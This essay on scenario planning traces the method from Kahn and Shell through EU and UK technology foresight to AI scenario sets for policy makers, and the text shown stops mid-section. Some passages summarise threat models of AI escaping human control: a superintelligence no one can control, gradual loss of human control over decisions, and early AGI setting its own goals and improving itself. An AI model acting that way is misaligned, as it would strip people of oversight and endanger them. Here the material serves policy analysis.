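# Scenario planning for AI: whether planners need a small set of named future worlds

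## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners describe a few different futures and then ask how a plan would fare in each. American defence analysts developed the practice in the 1950s, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business around 1970, and governments now use it for climate, land use and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Practitioners use its few terms loosely, which causes much of the confusion about scenarios.

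### The basic terms

Suppose a labour ministry must decide in 2026 how much to spend by 2030 on retraining office workers. The right amount depends largely on how good AI systems become at office work.

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is, that someone can later score against events. An analyst might tell the ministry that there is a 30 per cent chance that AI systems will handle most clerical work in insurance, without human checking, by the end of 2030. In January 2031 the ministry can see whether this happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The analyst scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. One score is little evidence of skill, since events with a 30 per cent chance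 should happen three times in ten, but the average over a few hundred forecasts is enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of one possible future, written to explore that future even if its author doesn't think it likely. The ministry's staff might describe a 2030 in which AI progress has slowed, firms have made do with the systems they already had, and clerical employment has shrunk more through retirement than through dismissal. To stay consistent, they could not also have the tax office replace half its caseworkers with AI agents in 2029, because nothing in the story would make the agents good enough. But they have not given this future a probability, so the scenario can't be scored, and a collapse in clerical employment in 2028 would not mean they had made an error.

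A *scenario set* is a few contrasting scenarios that planners use together. The ministry could borrow one from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which groups its futures into three trajectories, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. A set becomes a *taxonomy of worlds* when it sorts possible futures into named classes by stated criteria. The British trajectories come close to that because each has a test: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. An observer in 2030 could use those tests to say roughly which class the world was in, which would not be possible with a looser collection of stories.

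A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that strongly affects the outcome and whose course is unknown. For the ministry, the pace of AI progress is one, and so is the willingness of firms to let AI systems act unsupervised. The number of school-leavers in 2030 also matters, but it isn't a critical uncertainty because those children are already in school and the ministry can count them. The price of office chairs isn't one either, because although it is uncertain, it makes no difference to the outcome.

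*Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on how causes lead to outcomes. One of the ministry's economists might give a take-off by 2030 a 5 per cent chance and another 50 per cent. They might also disagree about whether capable AI would destroy clerical jobs or make clerks so productive that firms hire more of them. The Government Office for Science uses a stronger definition, in which even the range of possibilities is unknown and more data will not settle the matter. The claim about data is perhaps too strong for AI, because evidence from new systems settles some old disputes each year, though rarely before the budget is set.

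### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a scenario. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) excludes both predictions and preferences. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, includes desirable futures and the routes to them, and acknowledges that the variety of definitions can be confusing.

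In *Scenario Types and Techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues proposed sorting scenarios by what the user wants to know. Goeminne and Mutombo give the three questions in *The field of scenarios*: what will happen, what can happen, and how can someone reach a specific target? Predictive scenarios answer the first, exploratory scenarios the second, and normative scenarios the third. FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists two types of each kind, and the ministry could ask a question of every type.

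| Kind | Type | The ministry's question |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | How many clerical jobs will there be in 2030 if present trends hold? |
| Predictive | What-if | How many will there be if a court bans unsupervised AI decisions in 2028? |
| Exploratory | External | What could AI developers, employers and foreign governments do that the ministry does not control? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What could follow if the ministry doubles its retraining budget? |
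| Normative | Preserving | How can the ministry keep clerical unemployment below 5 per cent with the colleges and job centres it has? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can it meet that target if the present colleges and job centres stand in the way? |

Börjeson and colleagues count a forecast as one type of scenario. That makes sense in a catalogue of everything people do when they study the future, but it works poorly in a planning office, where readers need to know whether a document's author is making a claim about 2030 or offering something to think about. Keeping "forecast" for such claims and "scenario" for exploratory and normative work avoids the problem.

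### Two ways to judge an account of the future

A forecast is good if it matches what happens, whereas a scenario is good if it improves a plan. Even a scenario that matches 2030 in every detail has failed if nobody uses it. Suppose the ministry plans to spend its whole budget on a two-year course in accounting software. Its staff work through the three AI trajectories and see that the course is worthwhile only if progress slows, so they switch to shorter courses and keep some money in reserve. The exercise was useful even if none of the three futures happens as written.

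Van der Heijden, in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, describes a shift from asking what will happen to asking what we do if it happens. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers likewise write in *Harvard Business Review* (2013) that Shell's method has "never really been about predicting the future".

This second standard is much harder to apply. Anyone can check a forecast once the date has passed, but judging a scenario requires knowing what the planners would have done without it. Whatever happens, authors can also say they never predicted otherwise, and if nobody looks at the plans, there is no way to show that the scenario failed.

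Forecasts are much easier to check than scenarios, but the best-known argument for using scenarios anyway comes from Pierre Wack, the French economist who led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are usually right, and that this makes them dangerous. Forecasters generally assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they miss the change that makes a whole strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that national output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, give much the same reason for preferring scenarios to projections, which is that planners want to understand how the future may differ from the past.

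Wack's argument works best against forecasts that predict a single value. A forecaster who had put a 30 per cent chance on a recession in 1982 would have given managers some warning, and Wack has less to say about forecasts that give probabilities.

### From nuclear war to the oil business

Herman Kahn, whom most accounts call the founder of scenario planning, was an analyst at RAND, a think tank that advised the American military. He studied thermonuclear war. Nobody had fought one, so he had no record from which to project a trend, and he wrote out possible courses of events instead. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him notorious for arguing that such a war was possible and that a country could survive it.

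Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull's history *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives. Kahn found a ready market. Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that many corporate planners of the late 1960s had lost faith in forecasts built from recent sales, energy use and national output, and believed their firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come. In December 1969 the Hudson Institute began a study of the corporation and its environment, aimed at such firms. Kahn complained that calculation had crowded out judgement, and he saw scenarios partly as a way to train cautious planners to be more imaginative.

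Wack met Kahn in California in 1965, while working for Shell's French company. At about that time, he got to know Ted Newland, a Shell executive who shared his interest, at a Hudson Institute meeting. Newland was already working on long-range studies in London under Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning. Davidson brought Wack in around 1971 because, according to Wilkinson and Kupers in Harvard Business Review, he wanted someone who could hold the attention of Shell's most senior executives.

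### What Wack wanted to change

Wack's first attempts failed, by his own account. In France he took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, and combined them into four scenarios. Each pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, so the scenarios did not help managers. In 1971 the London team produced four scenarios for the world oil market. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could not use them. Wack calls such scenarios "first-generation". They quantify uncertainties that everyone already knows about, such as whether oil will be $20 or $40 a barrel.

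His remedy was to separate what was open from what was *predetermined*, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, planners can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

For oil, this meant studying each exporting country's interests. Saudi Arabia had the reserves to meet world demand but could not usefully spend the revenue, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank, which inflation would erode. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the oil. Wack's team concluded that no major exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. Future supply, which had looked uncertain, was therefore almost sure to fall short of Western forecasts, which assumed that producers would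 pump whatever the world demanded.

The scenarios of September 1972 fell into two families. In the first, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. The second had no disruption, and Wack included it largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect such a future. One of these scenarios, which he called the "three miracles", required huge oil discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to deplete their only asset, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If the provinces were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be under 3 per cent.

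The presentations went well, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. This shock shaped his theory. He concluded that every manager judges all options within a mental model of the business, which he called the "microcosm", and that even an excellent document about the outside world can leave that model unchanged. So he stopped treating the document as the product. He wanted managers to question their own picture of reality and rebuild it themselves, so the scenarios had to start from what worried them.

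For 1973 the planners therefore made the disruption their baseline. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five and fifteen years later, to measure Shell's *regret* if it prepared too early. Regret here is the gap between what Shell's preparations would achieve in such a world and what the best plan for that world would have achieved. Wack's second 1985 article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist's six scenarios. He found them beautifully written but impenetrable, and managers would not have known what to do with them.

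Oddly, the most famous scenarios in business rested on a forecast. By 1973 Wack held that a steep rise in oil prices was certain, though he left open its date, its size and the response. The scenarios owed much of their influence to that forecast coming true.

### Did scenarios save Shell?

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and within months oil prices had quadrupled. Shell's reputation for foresight dates from then. Art Kleiner's portrait of Wack in strategy+business was titled "The Man Who Saw the Future". The editors who introduced Wack's first article wrote that Shell's management was ready for the crisis, though not for its timing. Shell (2013), in a history of its own scenario work, claims gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace.

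Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and served on the scenario team, thinks Wack did no such thing. He first published his account in 2012 and returned to it a decade later, using the old scenario booklets. According to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, a Shell planning document of January 1971 allowed for no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973, nine months before the embargo, the highest price in the scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with that.

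The planners did issue a much starker warning in May 1973, in a report on oil and the world economy that their colleague Guy Jillings largely wrote. Jefferson gives Wack credit as a presenter, but quotes Davidson's remark that the work was "not a one man show". Jefferson is harsher about the team's later work. In 1974 Wack and Newland took seriously a scenario of peace and prosperity, the "New Belle Epoque", which most of their colleagues doubted. Jefferson suspected from 1976 that Iranians would overthrow the Shah, and says only one member of the team agreed.

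Jefferson was an insider with a grievance, so his account needs to be treated with care. Nobody can now check his private guess about the oil price, and his story makes him look rather good. The prices from the scenario books are better evidence because they come from documents of the time. Small discrepancies also suggest that people simplified the history when they retold it later. Wack heads his account of the 1973 scenarios "The Rapids", his image for the turbulence ahead. Jefferson dates the term to October 1974 and credits another colleague, Gareth Price, while strategy+business credits Wack and dates it to 1975.

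Turnbull finds more truth in the legend than its critics allow. He cites evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced Shell, and in government archives that they reached Edward Heath's cabinet. But he agrees that Wack and his admirers built up Wack's reputation afterwards, and he reports Fosbrook's doubt that the scenarios much affected Shell's operations. He also finds that Shell had a motive to present a frightening scenario, which helped it argue that consuming countries should save energy and leave the oil companies alone.

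Shell's planners saw before October 1973 that producers had good reason to hold back oil, and they told executives and governments so. But they had the date wrong by two years, and until May 1973 they had the price badly wrong. Other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that used forecasting to predict deliberate supply limits by members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel.

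The evidence that scenarios improved Shell's decisions is thinner. Wack himself says that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still doubted. This weakens the case for a method that is supposed to work beforehand, though he adds that companies from Finland to New Zealand then had a common language for the crisis. Jefferson says that in 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refiners out of an expansion, and that in his experience the team's main service was to restrain enthusiasm for heavy investment. But he also cites Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business, a costly venture that it gave up in 1981. Davidson traced the company's move into coal and nuclear power directly to the early scenario work. Jefferson still recommends the method but calls its history at Shell "somewhat chequered". The claim of billions is the company's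 own, and testing it would require a comparison with a similar firm that had planned from forecasts alone.

### The choice facing AI planners

People who plan for AI have several incompatible accounts of the next decade to consider. In one of the British scenarios, AI has added little to economic growth by 2030. In another, it outperforms experts at almost everything while its developers neglect safety. *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research within a few years. The labour ministry's retraining scheme might suit the first scenario and be useless in the other two.

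Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, worries that utopias and dystopias get most of the attention, and wants people to map the futures between them. The ministry could instead plan for the future it thinks most likely, commission better forecasts, or look for a plan that does not depend on which future occurs. Another option is for the ministry and everyone else who plans for AI to name a few of these futures and compare their plans across the same set.

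## How have governments used scenarios in technology policy?

There is plenty of evidence that governments publish scenarios on technology policy and some that officials use them in workshops, but very little that the scenarios change decisions. Such effects are hard to show even at Shell, where the planners worked in the same company as the people who decided whether to build refineries. Government scenario teams are usually further from the decision. An advisory body commissions the work and an institute writes it, while ministries, regional authorities or parliaments make the decisions.

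### Ambient intelligence and the European research budget

In May 2000 the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), which advised the European Commission on computing research, commissioned four scenarios of daily life in 2010. The Commission's foresight institute in Seville developed them with 35 outside experts, and *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presented them. *Ambient intelligence* meant computing that is hidden in furniture, clothes, vehicles and roads, recognises whoever is present, and responds to speech and gesture. Rivalry with America was part of the motive. Burgelman, one of the compilers, recalled about a decade later that European policy makers needed an independent vision that went beyond the American emphasis on infrastructure.

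The scenarios are short stories about named people. Maria's single wrist communicator handles the identity checks as she walks through immigration in a Far Eastern country. Dimitrios wears a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in his own voice and accent, and tries to put off his wife while he drinks his coffee. When Carmen asks for a lift to work, the system finds a non-smoking driver and pays him when she gets out. Annette and Solomon study in a group whose meeting room talks to each member and plans the day's work. The stories differ along two axes: whether the technology serves efficiency or sociability, and whether it serves individuals or communities.

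Ambient intelligence succeeds in all four scenarios. Ducatel and colleagues acknowledge that the stories complement each other and are not clearly distinct alternatives. None describes a 2010 in which people refuse the technology or cannot afford it. This suited the purpose, which was to start from an attractive future and work out what research would lead there. The set is therefore closer to normative than to exploratory scenarios. The Commission could use it to decide how to pursue ambient intelligence, but not to test whether doing so was worthwhile.

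Ducatel and colleagues wanted the stories to focus discussion of which computing research the European Union should fund through the Sixth Framework Programme, its research budget for 2002 to 2006. They derived five technical requirements from the stories, such as unobtrusive hardware and interfaces that feel natural, and six clusters of research, including one on security and trust. They also listed conditions for public acceptance, including an "off-switch" within reach of ordinary people.

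*Ambient Intelligence*, a special issue from ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes, confirms that ambient intelligence became a key concept of the Sixth Framework Programme. But the scenarios can explain little of this, because the idea came first. ISTAG had called for an "ambient intelligence landscape" in 1999, and the Commission had built the idea into its work programmes for 2000 and 2001. By the time the scenarios came out in February 2001, officials were already using the concept to develop the next budget.

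The stories themselves had a more visible effect on researchers. According to CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, a British advisory service publicised them to organisations that wanted European money, so applicants could see what the funder had in mind. Da Costa and Punie, in *Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, used them as the starting point for a research roadmap at the same Seville institute. They also questioned whether the technology would be useful to most people or would exclude some of them, an issue the stories had mostly passed over. For Amigo, a project under the EU's computing research programme, Magerkurth, Streitz and colleagues (2005) surveyed the ambient intelligence scenarios others had written by then in *Report on User Requirements*. ISTAG was still calling ambient intelligence "a stable yet evolving vision" when it consulted researchers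 on the Seventh Framework Programme.

By 2010 the field had its own research groups and conferences and had attracted considerable funding. José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010), in *Ambient Intelligence*, observe that one vision had strongly driven the field from the start. The scenarios very probably influenced what researchers proposed and the words they used. It is less clear whether the scenarios affected funding, since the 1999 statement might have had the same effect without them.

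### Four British worlds for 2055

The British government's Foresight programme asked the more open question of how science and technology could improve transport over the next 50 years. It was particularly interested in what could be gained from "intelligent infrastructure", meaning roads, railways and other networks that collect data and respond to it. Experts in workshops listed some 60 drivers of change and chose two critical uncertainties: whether people would accept intelligent infrastructure, and whether transport with a low environmental impact would become available. *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures* (Curry, Hodgson and colleagues, 2006) combined the possible outcomes of the two to describe four worlds.

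In *Perpetual Motion*, people accept the technology and transport is clean. Everyone is permanently connected, travel keeps growing, and stress has become a public health problem. In *Urban Colonies*, transport is clean but people distrust integrated systems, so planners build compact cities where nobody needs to travel far. In *Good Intentions*, people accept the technology but cheap clean energy never arrives. After decades of delay, the government rations travel through personal carbon allowances and tracks every car by satellite. *Tribal Trading* has neither clean transport nor trust. An energy shock has wrecked the economy, and people barter, travel by bicycle or horse, and defend local borders.

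Stephen Ladyman, a transport minister, launched the findings in January 2006. According to Science in Parliament's *Foresight brings clarity* (2007), the findings were meant to help organisations form long-term policies, so that decisions made soon would keep later opportunities open. This is a much vaguer target than a research budget because it has no date and no single decision-maker.

The project's staff used the scenarios in four workshops, with sixth-form students, regional bodies in the West Midlands, local bodies in the borough of Telford and Wrekin, and the retail and freight industry. The Midlands groups saw that their region could profit from road charges, because so much traffic passes through it. They worried about Telford, where many people depend on cars, and noticed that their canals would be valuable in the Tribal Trading scenario but in almost none of the others. They decided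 that "Good Intentions is not good enough", and that the region could end up in that scenario by putting off unpopular decisions. The freight and retail group mostly raised problems it already had, such as congestion, regulation and a shortage of drivers.

Some participants argued that Tribal Trading was implausible because a government would seize oil by force or rush to build nuclear power stations long before society broke down. Curry and colleagues replied that war would make matters worse and that the power stations would come too late, when the country might no longer be stable enough to run them safely. They also cited the *Limits to Growth* computer model, in which growth most often overshoots the available resources and then collapses. The model is weak evidence, because how often it collapses depends on what its builders put into it. The argument about delay is better, and it would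 matter to an energy ministry even if the rest of Tribal Trading never happened.

A transport adviser at the regional development agency said afterwards that the workshops had given everyone a clearer understanding of the uncertainties they had to address. She did not name any road, bus route or planning rule that would change as a result. To its credit, the government followed up with a one-year review, *Intelligent infrastructure futures*, which examines effects on stakeholders' decisions and policies between January 2006 and February 2007. But a year is early to look for the effects of a study that looks 50 years ahead, because a region can hold a meeting or redraft a strategy in that time but needs much longer to build a railway.

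Most national press reports concentrated on the bleakest of the four worlds, according to TransportXtra's *Papers focus on Foresight's worst case scenario*. The Daily Telegraph used the headline "Back to the future in a horse and cart".

### What the two sets missed

Both teams said they were not making predictions, but comparing their scenarios with later history can still reveal assumptions shared by all the scenarios in a set. The British set is easy to check because each scenario has a dated timeline whose first stage ends in 2025.

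| World | Event in the timeline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Motion | Britain starts building nuclear power plants in 2013 | Work on the first reactor at Hinkley Point C began in 2018, and it was unfinished in 2025 |
| Perpetual Motion | Engineers perfect lifelike remote meetings in 2020 | Remote meetings became routine in 2020, on ordinary laptops, because of a pandemic |
| Urban Colonies | Nationwide road pricing begins in 2015 | Britain had no nationwide road pricing by 2025 |
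| Tribal Trading | Oil reaches $200 a barrel in 2015 | Oil averaged roughly $50 a barrel that year |
| Tribal Trading | National output in 2022 is a fifth lower than in 2005 | Output was higher than in 2005 |
| Good Intentions | A traffic management pilot starts in the West Midlands in 2009 | A pilot opened on the M42 near Birmingham in 2006 |
| Good Intentions | Ten leading nations agree to share out carbon emissions in 2024 | They made no such agreement |

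The workshop participants judged Good Intentions the most plausible world in some respects, and parts of it resemble later events. In that scenario, traffic technology keeps failing, the public turns against it, and a tabloid campaigns against charges and surveillance. In 2023 the UK government cancelled all new "smart" motorways, partly because drivers did not trust them, and opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles cut down the cameras that enforced it. Even Tribal Trading, which many thought far-fetched, describes Russia switching from European energy customers to Asian ones, as it did after invading Ukraine in 2022.

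A more serious weakness is that in every world, someone charges people for using the transport network. Urban Colonies and Good Intentions have road charging across the country, Perpetual Motion pays for new buses with an expanded version of London's congestion charge, and in Tribal Trading the West Midlands sets up borders to collect transport revenue. In early 2007 about 1.8 million people signed a petition against road pricing, and the government gave up its national scheme. The Midlands groups had hoped to gain from charges on through traffic. The set included no world in which a prosperous Britain refused to charge drivers, which would have been useful for testing that hope.

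Other developments appear in none of the four worlds. Neither the timelines nor the 60 drivers include a pandemic, though one emptied Britain's trains within weeks and changed commuting for years. The "Europe-wide virus attack" that Urban Colonies places in 2021 appears to be a computer virus. Britain does not leave the European Union in any of the worlds, and in Perpetual Motion, EU funds are used to connect Birmingham to the continent's fast trains. AI steers cars, manages traffic and moves people's savings between accounts, but no system writes prose or software on request.

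Many details in the ISTAG stories came true, though often some years late. People now wear wrist devices that monitor their hearts, find a ride and pay for it without cash, and collect shopping from lockers. Software can imitate a person's voice on the telephone. Ducatel and colleagues also foresaw free services funded by advertising and others that rely on information users give away, but they were less successful with the overall picture. In Dimitrios's world, few people carry a mobile terminal because there is always a screen nearby. Instead, the smartphone put most of these services into one object that people carry with them and look at throughout the day. Carmen's lift comes from a general system called "AmI", and no company in the story sets the fare or keeps the data.

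Seven months after the report came out, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the politics of identifying people automatically. *The Mundane Computer*, a 2005 article, describes how the EU's work on ambient intelligence then became concerned with rebalancing personal privacy and state security. ISTAG's experts had already asked for research on privacy and control, so they had identified the right issue without foreseeing the attacks. Planners probably can't reasonably expect to do better than this. They can't list every possible shock, but they can examine the assumptions that all their scenarios share.

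### Scenarios for national security

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the country's intelligence agencies, publishes a *Global Trends* report around the start of each presidential term. *Global Trends 2040* (2021) describes five possible future worlds. In "Renaissance of Democracies", open societies led by the United States pull ahead in technology and prosperity. In "A World Adrift", the international order is weak and nobody leads it. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for leadership. In "Separate Silos", the world is divided into blocs that try to be self-sufficient. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global food crisis prompts a coalition led by the EU and China to act on the environment.

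The council does not recommend a national security strategy, but it writes for powerful people who are about to draft one, an advantage the British project lacked. Even so, it is hard to identify a decision that any of the five worlds changed. A president's advisers have their own convictions and a great deal of other intelligence, and a strategy that mentions competition with China would have mentioned it without the scenarios.

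A Canadian exercise dealt with AI alone. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. Three of the five scenarios include *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

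| World | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, though short of human level overall | People gradually lose control of decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
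| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these worlds because they expose neglected dangers, whether or not they are likely. They mainly recommend that governments start preparing now for human-level AI or superintelligence to arrive within five years. They argue for this timing from the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of credible scientists. Officials at the workshop discussed three superintelligent worlds, but that is no evidence for the timing, since the organisers chose the worlds beforehand.

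The exercise is more useful for comparing policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments encourage people to use AI in AI Stall and, because of the danger of Rogue ASI, that nobody build superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also identify one measure that helps with either scenario, and so is a small example of a robust plan: research and standards to make AI systems more reliable and controllable. Such systems are less likely to go wrong, and businesses are more willing to adopt tools they trust.

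AI Stall also shows how quickly a scenario for AI can age. In it, systems in 2030 are barely better than "today". The workshop took place in March 2025, but the report, published in 2026, describes a freeze at the 2026 level. Readers who take "today" to mean the date of the workshop are therefore considering a different world from those who take it to mean 2026.

Because the Privy Council Office was a host, the scenarios reached officials who advise the cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and hope more detailed planning will follow. The day is good evidence that officials worked with the scenarios. Only Canada's later budgets, laws or negotiating positions could show whether the scenarios changed a decision.

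### Playing a scenario out

In a role-play, the participants decide what governments and companies do, rather than a single author as in a written scenario. Avin explains that war games and similar exercises put people in opposing roles to see which strategies emerge and where the players can cooperate. When he surveyed methods for exploring AI futures, he knew of no such exercise about AI's long-term development. He concluded that good role-plays were an important tool, which led directly to the role-play *Intelligence Rising*.

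Its players act as leaders in governments and AI companies. They choose which capabilities their side will develop and which policies it will pursue, and facilitators work out the consequences before the next round. Players have to react to rivals whose plans they may not know. A company that wants to move carefully may find that a competitor has just gained a lead, or that its own government wants the technology sooner.

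*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races between developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered more than one might expect, because a rival who can steal a system doesn't need to develop it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

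Facilitators noticed these patterns in a game they helped design. Players will race if the rules reward whoever gets a powerful system first, so their racing is better evidence of the rules' effect than of how the American or Chinese government would behave. The findings about agreements are somewhat more informative because players had to discover for themselves what they could promise and verify, but someone playing a president for an afternoon risks nothing by breaking a treaty. The games may well have taught the participants something. To show an effect on policy, someone would need to compare what participants did back at work with what they had planned.

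Role-play is also harder to organize than reading. Avin warns that participatory exercises need considerable resources and expertise, government support, and the cooperation of both experts and laypeople.

### Why scenarios often fail to reach decisions

Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro (2009), in *Scenario Planning in Public Policy*, reviewed evaluations of how public bodies use scenarios. They found that governments use them mostly in the early phases of policy making, to raise awareness of an issue or start a debate. Officials less often use them directly to design a policy or choose between options. Volkery and Ribeiro attribute much of this pattern to institutional factors, including whether an organisation has an established way to bring long-term thinking into its ordinary work.

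The European and British cases fit this well and suggest more specific reasons. One is timing. ISTAG commissioned its stories after the Commission had adopted the idea behind them, so the stories could add detail to a priority but could hardly overturn it. Another is that the people in the workshop may not control the decision. The Telford group could discuss national road pricing, but only the national government could introduce it. Scenarios also often cover a different period from the decisions people have to make. A haulier who must replace lorries in three years has little use for a story about 2055.

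Audiences also prefer some worlds to others. Curry and colleagues noticed that Perpetual Motion appealed particularly to business people, scientists and technologists, and suggested that these groups liked its familiar theme of technology overcoming constraints. The retail and freight group thought its industry was heading for that world and considered it the most favourable. If people leave a workshop with the future they already expected, they have gained little from the other three worlds.

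A rule about how officials assess proposals may therefore do more than another workshop. The National Infrastructure Commission's *National Infrastructure Assessment* takes this approach to British infrastructure, calling for proposals that perform well across many scenarios and for projects built in stages, so that planners can learn from the first steps and adjust the later ones. This advice is consistent with the Foresight project, but that does not prove that one led to the other. The commission also warns against plans that rely too heavily on one possible future or one set of futures. Officials who tested every road and railway against the same four worlds for 20 years would be vulnerable to whatever assumptions those worlds shared, as the Midlands groups were with road pricing.

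Much of the uncertainty about scenarios' influence comes from poor records, which would be easy to improve. The labour ministry with the retraining budget could record its planned spending before and after its staff work through a set of scenarios, with the reasons for any change. If the plan changes and the staff can identify which scenario led them to change it, the ministry has some evidence that the scenarios affected its decision, though it still would not know whether the new decision was better.

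## How is a small set of future worlds built?

The simplest way to build a scenario set is to cross two critical uncertainties. Planners name two opposite outcomes for each uncertainty and write a story for each of the four combinations. The British Foresight programme built its four transport worlds with such a *two-by-two matrix*. The labour ministry with the retraining budget could cross the pace of AI progress with firms' willingness to let AI systems act unsupervised.

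| | Firms insist on human checks | Firms let AI act alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Clerks use AI as a better spreadsheet, and few lose their jobs | Firms hand routine work to mediocre systems, then rehire clerks to fix the mistakes |
| AI progress continues | One clerk checks the work of ten AI agents | Insurers close whole claims departments |

Four worlds are easy to remember, and because none is in the middle, readers are less tempted to treat one as the official forecast. But the two factors need to be largely independent. If firms always trusted AI more as it improved, a world of capable AI and constant human checks would hardly be possible, and nobody would believe the ministry's description of it.

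The main drawback of the matrix is that it leaves out most combinations of the factors outside its two axes. Suppose the ministry cares about five factors with two outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. The matrix fixes two factors and leaves three open, so each of its four cells contains eight different worlds. The author writes up one of the eight and drops the other seven, though nobody has decided that they are impossible. In the British transport set, for example, road charging was not an axis, and all four worlds included some form of it.

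### Listing every combination

*Morphological analysis* handles more factors by listing every combination of their values and removing combinations whose values cannot occur together. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used it with expert workshops to build its first AI scenarios in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed.

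GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from 27 uncertain factors and groups them into five critical uncertainties. For each, it describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. One of these outcomes involves early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks.

| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
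| Capability | AI improves gradually, and people oversee it | Early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large companies own most systems, and chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers run their own systems, and chips and data are plentiful |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace, and people can interpret the models | Safety methods lag, and AI runs some critical systems anyway |
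| Use | AI is part of daily life, and the public likes it | AI products are unattractive, and the public dislikes them |
| Global cooperation | Governments share resources and align their rules | Governments withhold resources, and conflict grows |

Grouping the 27 factors into five uncertainties reduced the number of combinations far more than any later step. With two possible outcomes each, 27 factors would give about 134 million combinations, while five uncertainties give 32. But all the factors in a group then have to change together, so the axes cannot represent a world in which a few companies own every leading system although chips are plentiful, or one in which everybody uses AI and resents it. GO-Science concedes that two outcomes per uncertainty are unrealistically few. The team accepted this to keep the number of worlds manageable, and restored the detail when they wrote the stories.

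### Ruling out a pair

The team then checked each extreme against the extremes of every other axis. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there were 40 checks. GO-Science's account of the method does not include any pair that failed, but an invented example shows how the elimination works.

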